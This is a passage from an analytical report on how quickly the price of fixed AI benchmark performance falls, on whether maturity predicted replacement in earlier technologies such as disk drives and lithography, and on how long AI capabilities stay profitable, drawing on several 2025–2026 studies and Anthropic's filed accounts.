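| Revenue | Lags | Wider adoption, higher prices, customers from uncounted suppliers |
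| Chip rents | Can lead when companies rent for training, and lag when they rent to serve customers | Chip shortages, optimistic buyers |

A company's internal success rates can change before other measures do, because its staff can use a model before it goes on sale. This helps outsiders less, since they see the figures only when the company chooses to publish them.

Revenue lags behind model improvements because customers need time to test a model, sign contracts and reorganise their work. It could also keep rising for years after models stopped improving. If 10% of the people who could profitably use today's models were doing so, and that number doubled every year, use would still grow eightfold over three years. Todd's example of a $30 task that costs $0.30 suggests there may be plenty of room for such growth, although the cost of checking reduces it. A price war could also cut revenue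 while models were improving quickly.

Of these signals, success on delegated work tracks capability most closely, and companies could make it much more informative. OpenAI could keep a fixed sample of past requests, with the files and instructions the agent had at the time, and test every new model on it. The success rate could then rise only if the model or its tools had improved. If people who knew the projects also timed themselves on part of the sample, researchers could compare the models' time horizons on it directly with METR's.

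## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

The price of a fixed capability is the lowest price of a stated level of performance on a given date. To measure how fast it falls, researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it on each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time.

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a fixed capability falls, using six benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. Each later model in the table was the cheapest so far to score at least 33%.

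| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

From the first row to the last, the price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reported 40-fold a year, because its fitted line starts above the first price and ends below the last one.

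Every price drop in the table came from a new model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for *The Price of Progress* and found only one case of a company changing a closed model's price after release. Customers therefore have to switch models to get most of the savings.

The rate also depends on the chosen score. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The highest was for GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. The price of matching that score fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, which the fit converted into an annual rate. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest falls would last, since they had all happened within the previous year.

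### Tokens, answers and correct answers

Sellers list prices per token, but buyers care about the price of an answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies, so the price of an answer can rise even while the price per token falls.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose measuring the expected cost of one correct solution. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a correct solution takes 1/*p* attempts on average and costs *c*/*p*. An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge:

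| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Success rate | 25% | 80% |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.04 | $0.025 |

The price per token fell by 80%, the cost per attempt doubled, and the cost per correct answer fell by 38%. The formula assumes that recognising a correct answer is free, which is reasonable for a maths problem with an automatic checker but not for most office work.

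None of these figures measures what the seller spends on the chips, electricity and staff needed to run the model, which companies rarely publish. A price can fall because the model became cheaper to run, because competition reduced the seller's profit margin, or because the seller chose to sell at a loss.

### Thirteen times cheaper each year

Roodman and Emberson (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured cost per question instead of price per token. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, they looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, including by changing a model's reasoning setting. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, it halves about every 3.3 months and falls roughly 13-fold in a year.

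*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates this with the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. A version of OpenAI's o3 from January 2025 reached that score for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop by Roodman and Bye's calculation.

This example is far from typical. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. Part of the difference is that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. On average, they fall 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. If the pace slowed evenly from the first rate to the second, the cost would still fall only about 136-fold in 18 months.

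Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a score is usually one its developer built to be good, not cheap. Smaller models that reach the same score later can sell for much less.

The pace also varies by subject. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics, but only 7- to 10-fold on games.

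### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These multiples only make sense for logarithmic rates. Dividing 13 by 18 gives less than 1, which would mean that batteries had become more expensive. Dividing the logarithm of 13 instead gives these approximate rates:

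| Technology | Fall in price per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 92% | 3.3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 35% | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 5% | 15 years |

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because the AI figure covers three years of benchmark data, plus coarser evidence going back to November 2021, while the electricity figure covers a century. Also, a kilowatt-hour is the same product whoever sells it, whereas two models with the same exam score may differ greatly at other work. Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact.

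### Better methods, cheaper chips and competition

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out why prices fall. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest archived price and fitted

ln(cost) = *a* + *b* × ln(score / (1 − score)) + *c* × (date)

The constant *c* gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. In that analysis, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

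They then repeated the analysis with open-weight models alone. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The difference between this trend and the overall one gives a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking margins. After also removing a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, they attributed the rest of the price decline to better methods.

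| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

"Better methods" here includes better training data, small models that learn from larger ones, and designs that use only part of the network for each token. It refers to the computing needed to run a model, not to train one. With Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate, that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the contribution of methods falls only slightly, to about 3.1-fold.

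The estimate for competition is much less certain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval is 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and 2.2 to 9.6 for open-weight models, so the two trends could easily be the same. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, the interval is so wide that costs at a fixed score might not have fallen at all.

### A price index for the whole market

A statistics office tracking AI prices would need an average over many products, not just the cheapest one. Zhu (2026) built such an index in *The Price of Intelligence* from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, and estimated capability on a single scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores.

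The simplest index tracks each model's own price from month to month, which is how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures software prices. For AI models, this index fell by 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%, from January 2025 to July 2026. (A fall of *x* log points is a fall of 1 − e^(−*x*).) But the index doesn't change when a company launches a much better model at the price of its old one, because it only tracks the prices of existing models.

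Zhu therefore also calculated a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality, by fitting

ln(price) = *α* + *β* × capability + *δ*ₜ

where *β* is the extra price that more capable models command and *δ*ₜ is the price level in month *t*. In Zhu's main analysis, *β* was typically about 0.56 for each standard deviation of capability, so a model one standard deviation better cost about 75% more. If the average model improved by that much while its price stayed the same, the index would fall by 0.56, or 43%.

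The hedonic index fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, so the entire fall came from rising capability. Zhu's August version of the paper gave larger falls of 0.10 and 0.73 log points (10% and 52%), but it included a month for which most prices came from a different source. The November version leaves that month out.

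The index fell in steps, when companies released cheap and capable models. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate decline.

### Why thirteenfold and 40% can both be right

A 40% fall means prices drop 1.7-fold a year, which seems to contradict Roodman and Emberson.

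| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Lowest price per token for a score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman and Emberson | Lowest cost per question for a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Average list price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
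| Zhu, same models only | Average list price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

The lowest price for a capability can fall much faster than the average price. Suppose ten equally capable models cost $10 each and an eleventh enters at $1. The lowest price falls by 90%, but the geometric mean, the kind of average a price index uses, falls by only 19%. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest model would therefore see a much faster decline than the index shows.

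But that can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu found that the cheapest sellers' prices fell too. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37% a year. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57% a year, or 2.3-fold, though that figure is very uncertain.

The difference between price per token and price per question probably matters more. If a new model has the same capability and price per token as an old one but needs a tenth of the tokens, the cost per question falls tenfold and Zhu's index doesn't change. The GPQA Diamond example must involve very cheap tokens, very short answers or both, because $0.0004 buys only 400 tokens at $1 per million.

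Roodman and Emberson also compare models on one test at a time, whereas Zhu's scale combines many tests. A small model that is unusually good at science questions could match an older model on GPQA Diamond at a record low price while ranking well below it overall.

The periods also differ. The lowest price per token for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond had already fallen about 300-fold before Zhu's index begins in January 2025. But Zhu cites an OECD index of AI prices that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year. So even in the earlier period, a broad index fell much more slowly than the lowest prices.

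Zhu's data hint that prices for the models customers actually buy may be falling at a rate closer to the faster estimates. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quality-adjusted prices fell 7-fold in 2025, or 21-fold when heavily used models were given more weight. But these models are a small and unusual sample, and even without the weights their prices fell far faster than the full index.

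The choice of measure also affects the comparison with other technologies. At 0.51 log points a year, AI would be getting cheaper slightly faster than computing (0.43) but more slowly than DNA sequencing (0.64).

### From benchmark questions to finished work

The August version of Zhu's paper reported no fall in the cost per completed task, but the November version withdrew that result. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, taken in summer 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Depending on the method, quality-adjusted cost rose by 0.31 or 0.79 log points a year, or fell by 0.48, and all the intervals included zero. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set low-cost records in Roodman and Emberson's study, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

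*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, reports a much faster decline. It uses cost-per-task data from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds that a given capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. However, these are still benchmark tasks.

A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also involves retries, extra software and a person who approves the result, and expected its total cost to fall much more slowly. The earlier example of a one-hour coding task supports this view. With an 80% success rate, a task costs $13.80 on average, of which $0.30 is for the agent's work and the rest is for checking and redoing it. If the agent became 13 times cheaper, the total would fall by 2%, to $13.52.

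### Leaked questions, small models and subsidies

Small errors in benchmark scores can cause large errors in the measured price of a capability. In May 2024, the cheapest model that scored at least 39% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.13 per million tokens, while the cheapest that scored at least 53% cost $7.50. If leaked test questions had raised the cheaper model's score by 14 points, the price of a 53% score would have seemed to fall 58-fold. A leak that large would be unusual, but a much smaller one can cause the same kind of error when a cheap model is just below the chosen score.

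Zhu looked for signs of leaked questions in the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years, which could be because newer models had seen the questions or because old and new models differ in other ways. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated fall in quality-adjusted price from 40% a year to 29%, with an interval that includes zero. The results support Lewis's objection to combined scales, because the distances between models are not robust even though their order is.

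Developers can also train small models to do well on exams. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, set the final low price for several scores in Epoch AI's 2025 data, including the one behind the 900-fold figure. Replacing it with the next cheapest models lowers that rate to roughly 150-fold a year. Phi 4 does not appear among the cheapest models that match GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Its $0.12 price would have been the lowest, so either its rating was too low or Epoch AI had no rating for it.

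This kind of training may also partly explain why costs fell more slowly on games than on mathematics, since companies work hard to improve their models' mathematics. But costs on games still fell at least 7-fold a year, so training for mathematics tests can't explain most of the decline.

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked about subsidies, since investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. A constant subsidy lowers the price but doesn't change how fast it falls. A growing subsidy makes the price fall faster, but it would have to grow enormously to explain a 13-fold yearly fall. Over three years, such a fall makes AI about 2,200 times cheaper. If sellers had covered their full costs at the start and only half of them at the end, their costs would still have fallen 10-fold a year. If they had covered only a tenth at the end, their costs would have fallen 6-fold a year.

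Zhu's index is much more sensitive to subsidies because it fell only about 2.1-fold in 18 months. Sellers could have caused nearly all of that drop by going from covering their full costs to covering half of them. If large customers' unpublished discounts grew over the period, the prices they paid fell faster than list prices.

### Why the best model can keep getting more expensive

The price of the best available performance can rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Tokens generally became cheaper, but the best models were larger and used many more of them. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

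If a fixed capability becomes 10 times cheaper each year while the best model becomes 5 times more expensive to use, then after one year the new best model costs 50 times as much as the cheapest way to match the old one. Customers who always use the best model pay more each year, even though the capabilities they already had get cheaper.

Some of the improvement in benchmark scores therefore comes from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, they found that scores improved only about half as fast among cost-efficient models. Higher spending made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The estimates for the best models rely on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark and end in November 2025, so the exact growth rates are uncertain.

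The cheapest version of an older capability has sometimes come from a frontier company and sometimes from a rival. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models are less of a threat to frontier companies than they appear, because those companies also keep lowering the cost of a given level of performance. The GPQA Diamond example fits this argument, since OpenAI made both models. In November 2025, however, most of the best low- and mid-priced models on the same test were open-weight.

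## Whether maturity predicted the next step in earlier technologies

The advice to leave a technology once its gains slow is much older than language models. Its best-known source is the 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* by Richard Foster, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. Foster argued that a technology's performance follows an S-curve when plotted against the effort spent on it. The flat top of the curve is maturity, where more work achieves little, and he advised firms that reach it to move their research to the next technology.

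Suppose $10 million of research used to improve a product by 20% and now improves it by 2%, while the same money would improve a younger rival technology by 15%. The rival may still be worse, but it will probably overtake the older product. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) summarises Foster's view that replacement happens when the new technology's curve crosses the old one's.

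Peters's (1986) review reduced the book to the advice that big companies should cannibalise their own products "just when they are most lucrative". On this view, a company can't rely on falling profits as a warning, because a mature product may be earning more than ever. The company has to recognise the warning in the performance curve at the time.

### Plateaus that firms create themselves

Clayton Christensen, a business scholar at Harvard, tested the theory on disk drives in the two-part *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). The first part covers components, such as the heads that read and write data. Progress in each component followed an S-curve, but the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. Some firms decided that the older ferrite heads had little room left to improve and moved to thin-film heads. Others kept refining ferrite heads and improved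 them much further.

Christensen concluded that a plateau can result from a forecast that a technology is maturing, though people assume the plateau led to the forecast. Foster's curve plots performance against effort, but most charts plot it against time. Suppose 100 engineers, each contributing equally, improve a component by 10 units a year. If managers decide that the component is mature and move 80 of them to its successor, progress falls to 2 units a year. On a chart against time, the managers seem to have been right, even though each remaining engineer achieves as much as before.

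Firms that switched components early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept the old ones longer. Established firms also handled new components better than newcomers did, the opposite of what Foster's subtitle suggests.

Newcomers did have the advantage when the design of the whole drive changed. Their smaller drives at first stored less than the large ones they eventually replaced, so they looked inferior when compared on capacity. Newcomers sold them to makers of smaller computers, who cared more about size, and improved them until they could compete in the older markets. A firm that tracked only the capacity of its own drives could therefore overlook the rival that threatened it most.

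New technology was also risky for newcomers. Disk-drive firms that entered new market segments with proven components were significantly more likely to survive than those that entered established segments with newer, better components.

If progress depends on what firms choose to work on, as Christensen's results suggest, it is odd that S-curves appear so regularly. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) argues that an S-curve outlines the range of results a firm could reach by exploring new approaches or exploiting known ones. A firm's actual path then reflects its strategy as well as the technology's limits.

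OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat for a long time, which looked like maturity, but then fell rapidly in 2026. To tell whether the plateau was a real limit or a change of priorities, an outsider would need to know how much effort the company was still putting into pretraining.

### Long waits and sudden jumps

Progress can stop for years and then resume, even when effort continues. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. They measured each technology by a main feature its buyers cared about, such as recording density for memory, resolution for printers and speed for data transfer.

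Most of the 14 technologies didn't follow a single S-curve. Their performance usually stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. Some pairs of rival technologies traded the lead several times and others never did, unlike the standard pattern in which the new technology starts behind the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead.

Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. A firm that had abandoned gas discharge during the flat period would have been right that progress had stopped, but wrong to assume it had stopped for good.

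Part of the step pattern may come from how researchers measure progress. If they record the best product on sale, the curve rises only when a better one launches, so even steady laboratory progress appears as steps. That can explain short flat periods, but is unlikely to explain a plateau of almost 20 years. The steps could also be a series of small S-curves, in which case a flat stretch means only that one method has reached its limit.

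Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned the pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which estimates when a technology will next improve and by how much. They compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies, and it predicted better than traditional growth curves. Technologies with long average waits between improvements still improved in large steps, so a long wait did not mean that only small improvements remained.

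A plateau may be weak evidence about when the next improvement will come. If improvements arrive at random, four years apart on average, 47% of waits will last more than three years. After three years without an improvement, the expected remaining wait is still four years. Real improvements aren't perfectly random, but a firm would need other evidence, such as a known physical limit, to conclude that the current wait is different from earlier ones.

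### Forecasting costs without a stage called maturity

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied costs instead of performance. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then forecast later costs from past dates, using only the few years of data before each date.

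Their model is a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is that year's random shock. The model has no limit on improvement and no maturity stage, so it predicts the same percentage fall in cost every year, however old the technology is.

The random walk and a trend line also give different predictions after a bad year. Suppose a product costs $100 and its price normally falls by 10% a year, but this year it doesn't fall at all. A trend line still predicts $81 for next year, because it assumes that the price will make up the missed fall. The random walk predicts $90, because it assumes that the price will go back to falling at its usual rate without making up the missed fall.

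In the 53 records, a slow year made another slow year somewhat more likely. Farmer and Lafond extended the model to include this, so that a shock affects the next year's change but none after that. A recent slowdown therefore helps somewhat to predict the near future, but much less than a theory of maturity would imply.

Forecast errors grow with distance for two reasons. Random shocks accumulate, and any error in the estimated drift repeats every year. If a forecaster uses the last *m* yearly changes to predict the cost *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

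*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The *τ* in the last bracket comes from the accumulating shocks, and *τ*²/*m* comes from the error in the drift. For transistors, *μ* is −0.50 and *K* is 0.24. With ten years of past changes, the formula gives these results:

| Years ahead | Predicted fall in cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | a factor of 1.3 |
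| 5 | 12-fold | a factor of 2.1 |
| 10 | 148-fold | a factor of 3.4 |

The ten-year error is large, but small compared with the predicted fall in cost. At their usual pace of improvement, transistors would reach a given cost about two and a half years earlier or later than predicted.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the sample, with its cost falling 2.3-fold a year on average, but its *K* was 0.83. If its shocks follow a normal distribution, there would be no fall in about one year in six, even with the underlying trend unchanged. AI prices at a fixed benchmark score have fallen about 13-fold a year. If Farmer and Lafond's relationship between speed and shocks held at that pace, there would be no fall in about one year in ten. That is a rough guess, because AI prices have fallen three times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as anything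 in the sample. Still, a pause of a few months in AI prices would be poor evidence that the decline was over.

The results probably make steady progress look somewhat more dependable than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each one's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that improved for a while and then stopped for good was more likely to be among the 13 they dropped. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, so some technologies stop getting cheaper for very long periods.

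Maturity might depend on how much of a product the world has made instead of how old the technology is. Under Wright's law, another common forecasting rule, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this rule with forecasts based on time alone. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. This makes sense because production that grows at a steady percentage doubles at regular intervals, so both rules predict nearly the same costs. Counting production would therefore have given little extra warning of a slowdown.

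### Better technologies that didn't take over

Even if a firm could tell when one technology had stopped improving, it would still need to know when customers would switch to the next. Adner and Kapoor studied this in lithography, which uses light or other beams to print circuits onto silicon chips. They used sales data and interviews with 32 industry experts to examine ten cases from 1972 to 2009 in which a new generation of equipment competed with the dominant one.

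The lithography industry is a good test because every new generation of machines could print finer details than the dominant one when it first went on sale. Customers knew about the new machines and wanted finer details. If outperforming the dominant generation were enough, each new one should have taken over quickly. Some did, but others took much longer, and electron-beam, X-ray and 157-nanometre lithography were never widely adopted.

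Adner and Kapoor explain the differences by separating a technology's performance as developed from its performance as used. An electric car's battery and design determine the first, but the second also depends on charging stations, which the carmaker may not control. A new technology can therefore be held back by missing complements, the other products that customers need to use with it. Meanwhile, improvements in components and complements can extend the life of the old technology. Together, these two factors give four predictions:

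| New technology's complements | Old technology's room to improve | Expected replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Little | Fast |
| Ready | Much | Gradual, with a long period of coexistence |
| Not ready | Little | Delayed, then fast |
| Not ready | Much | Slowest |

Lithography shows how much an old technology can gain. The smallest detail a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light, so moving from 193 to 157 nanometres would have made details 19% smaller. But engineers also found they could put water between the lens and the chip. Water shortens the wavelength of 193-nanometre light to about 134 nanometres, which is less than the 157 nanometres of the new light in air. The water-based version of the old technology succeeded almost immediately, while the 157-nanometre machines failed.

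Adner and Kapoor report strong support for their framework, but they tested it on only ten cases from one industry and rated each technology's complements and room to improve as simply high or low. They also made those ratings after the outcomes were known. A manager in the middle of a transition would find it harder to judge how much the old technology could still improve, the same problem disk-drive firms faced with ferrite heads.

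The distinction between performance as developed and performance as used applies fairly directly to AI. Benchmarks mostly measure performance as developed, while success on requests from a company's own staff is closer to performance as used. Quick ways to check an agent's work are an important complement, because without them even a capable agent may save no money. Better checking tools can also make older and cheaper models more useful, whereas charging stations do nothing for petrol cars. These tools could therefore speed up the adoption of a new model or keep an old one in use for longer, depending on which model's mistakes they catch at lower cost.

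Market growth may be a better warning of replacement than technical progress. Adner and Kapoor expect an old technology to keep a high share of a growing market while it is still improving and its successor isn't ready. If the old technology has stopped improving and its successor lacks only the complements it needs, they expect the old one to keep its share but the market to stop growing. Customers may then leave quickly once the complements arrive. Market share alone would not distinguish the two cases.

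A firm can also move from one technology to the next gradually. *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James, 2021) points out that old and new technologies can coexist for a long time, and that firms can sell to customers who use both. Slowing gains can be a good reason to start work on a successor, since developing one takes time and the slowdown may be permanent, but they are a much weaker reason to stop selling or improving the old product.

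## How long an AI capability stays profitable

A developer pays for a new capability before selling any of it, then earns the money back month by month:

monthly gross profit = (price per task − serving cost per task) × number of tasks

A capability pays for itself once the profits from selling it equal its development cost. How soon that happens depends largely on how many months the developer sells it without a close rival and how fast profit falls after one arrives.

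Development cost is hard to reduce to one figure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) cites press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. A developer that counts only the final training run will conclude too early that it has broken even. Charging every experiment to one model overstates that model's cost, because later models use the results too.

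### An illustrative case

Suppose a capability costs *D* = $2 billion to develop and earns a gross profit of *G* = $300 million a month. It has no close rival for *L* months, and after that its gross profit halves every *H* months. Over its whole life it earns

*G* × (*L* + *H*/ln 2)

The developer recovers its money if *L* + *H*/ln 2 is larger than *D*/*G*, the number of months of full profit needed to cover the cost.

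The developer earns $1.2 billion during four months without a rival. If its profit then halves every 3.3 months, as the cost of a given benchmark score has, and the number of tasks stays the same, it earns about $1.4 billion more over the rest of the capability's life. It recovers its $2 billion cost after about eight months and eventually makes a net profit of $0.6 billion. If its lead were shorter than 1.9 months, it would never recover the cost.

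In the table, volume changes only after the lead ends, and profit per task always halves every 3.3 months from then on.

| Months without a rival | Volume afterwards | Lifetime gross profit | Cost recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | $1.7 billion | never |
| 2 | constant | $2.0 billion | 21 months |
| 4 | constant | $2.6 billion | 8 months |
| 6 | constant | $3.2 billion | 7 months |
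| 4 | halves every 6 months | $2.1 billion | 10 months |
| 4 | doubles every 6 months | $4.4 billion | 7 months |
| 1 | doubles every 6 months | $3.5 billion | 9 months |

Growing volume can make up for a short lead over competitors. A capability that has the market to itself for one month and then grows fast earns more than one that has the market to itself for six months and then has no growth.

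The 3.3-month figure describes the cheapest offer, and a seller's profit can fall faster or slower than that price. If a task sells for $10 and costs $4 to serve, the profit is $6. If the price halves but the serving cost stays at $4, profit drops by 83%, to $1. If the serving cost falls to $0.80 at the same time, profit drops by only 30%, to $4.20. Some customers will also keep paying the old price for months because they haven't looked for a cheaper model or don't trust one yet.

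### How long leads have lasted

A model's lead ends for a buyer when another model does about the same job for less money. The five cases below give list prices per token.

| Leading model | Cheaper close follower | Time between them | Follower's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Mistral Large | 11 months | 84% lower |
| o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | under 2 months | 96% lower |
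| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Terra | about 3 months | 60% lower |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 1 month | 40–50% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-6.1 Sol | under 1 month | reportedly 80% lower |

"Close" means something different in each row. Mistral Large matched GPT-4 on one science exam. DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind o1 on the ECI, and its May 2025 update closed most of that gap. GPT-5.6 Sol was a point or two behind Claude Fable 5 on the same index. The evidence for GPT-5.6 Terra is OpenAI's own claim at launch, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. OpenAI cut Terra's price by a further 20% in July.

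The GPT-6 case would be the most striking if the reports are right. Willison puts Astra's price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a fifth of that would be $2 and $10. Both models have saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, so that test can't show whether they are equally good at harder work.

Three of the five leads are shorter than the 1.9 months that the illustrative developer needs. These short leads overstate the problem, because five well-known cases are not a random sample and customers don't leave on the day a follower appears. In two of the cases, the follower also came from the same company, so OpenAI keeps the customer at a lower price instead of losing them to Anthropic.

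Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep an advantage with a fixed level of capability and would have to keep improving its models or offer better services around them.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

The filing for Anthropic's 2026 stock-market listing provides real accounts, but only for the whole company. The figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*. Subtraction and Sacra's ratios of revenue to computing supply the missing entries for the first half of the year.

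| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that spring was Anthropic's only profitable quarter out of seven. Anthropic blamed the summer loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under multi-year contracts, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

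Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit in both quarters. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports adjusted operating margins of 19% in spring and 15% in summer. Based on the revenue in the table, adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion even as the margin fell, so a falling margin alone doesn't show that a business's profit is shrinking.

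The computing bill, which covers both serving customers and developing models, was 48% of revenue in spring and 58% in summer. Serving customers accounted for at most that much, so the gross margin after computing costs was at least 52% in spring and 42% in summer. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated a spring gross margin of about 44%, which looks too low unless serving customers involves large costs besides computing.

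Galileo Research (2026) cites a much higher estimate from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin on serving was 38% when its annualised revenue was $9 billion and above 70% when revenue had reached $44 billion. At a 70% margin, serving would have cost $5.1 billion in the summer quarter, leaving $4.8 billion of computing for development. The estimate is secondhand, and the expensive short-term computing may have lowered the true margin by that quarter.

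Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts as revenue the full amount customers pay through cloud companies such as Amazon, then records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense. Gross margin doesn't subtract that expense, so it overstates what Anthropic keeps from those sales.

A year earlier, gross profit clearly didn't cover training costs. Leaked figures in *Private Company Research Note* put training costs at $4.1 billion in 2025 and the gross margin at 40%. On revenue of $4.6 billion, gross profit would have been about $1.8 billion, less than half the cost of training.

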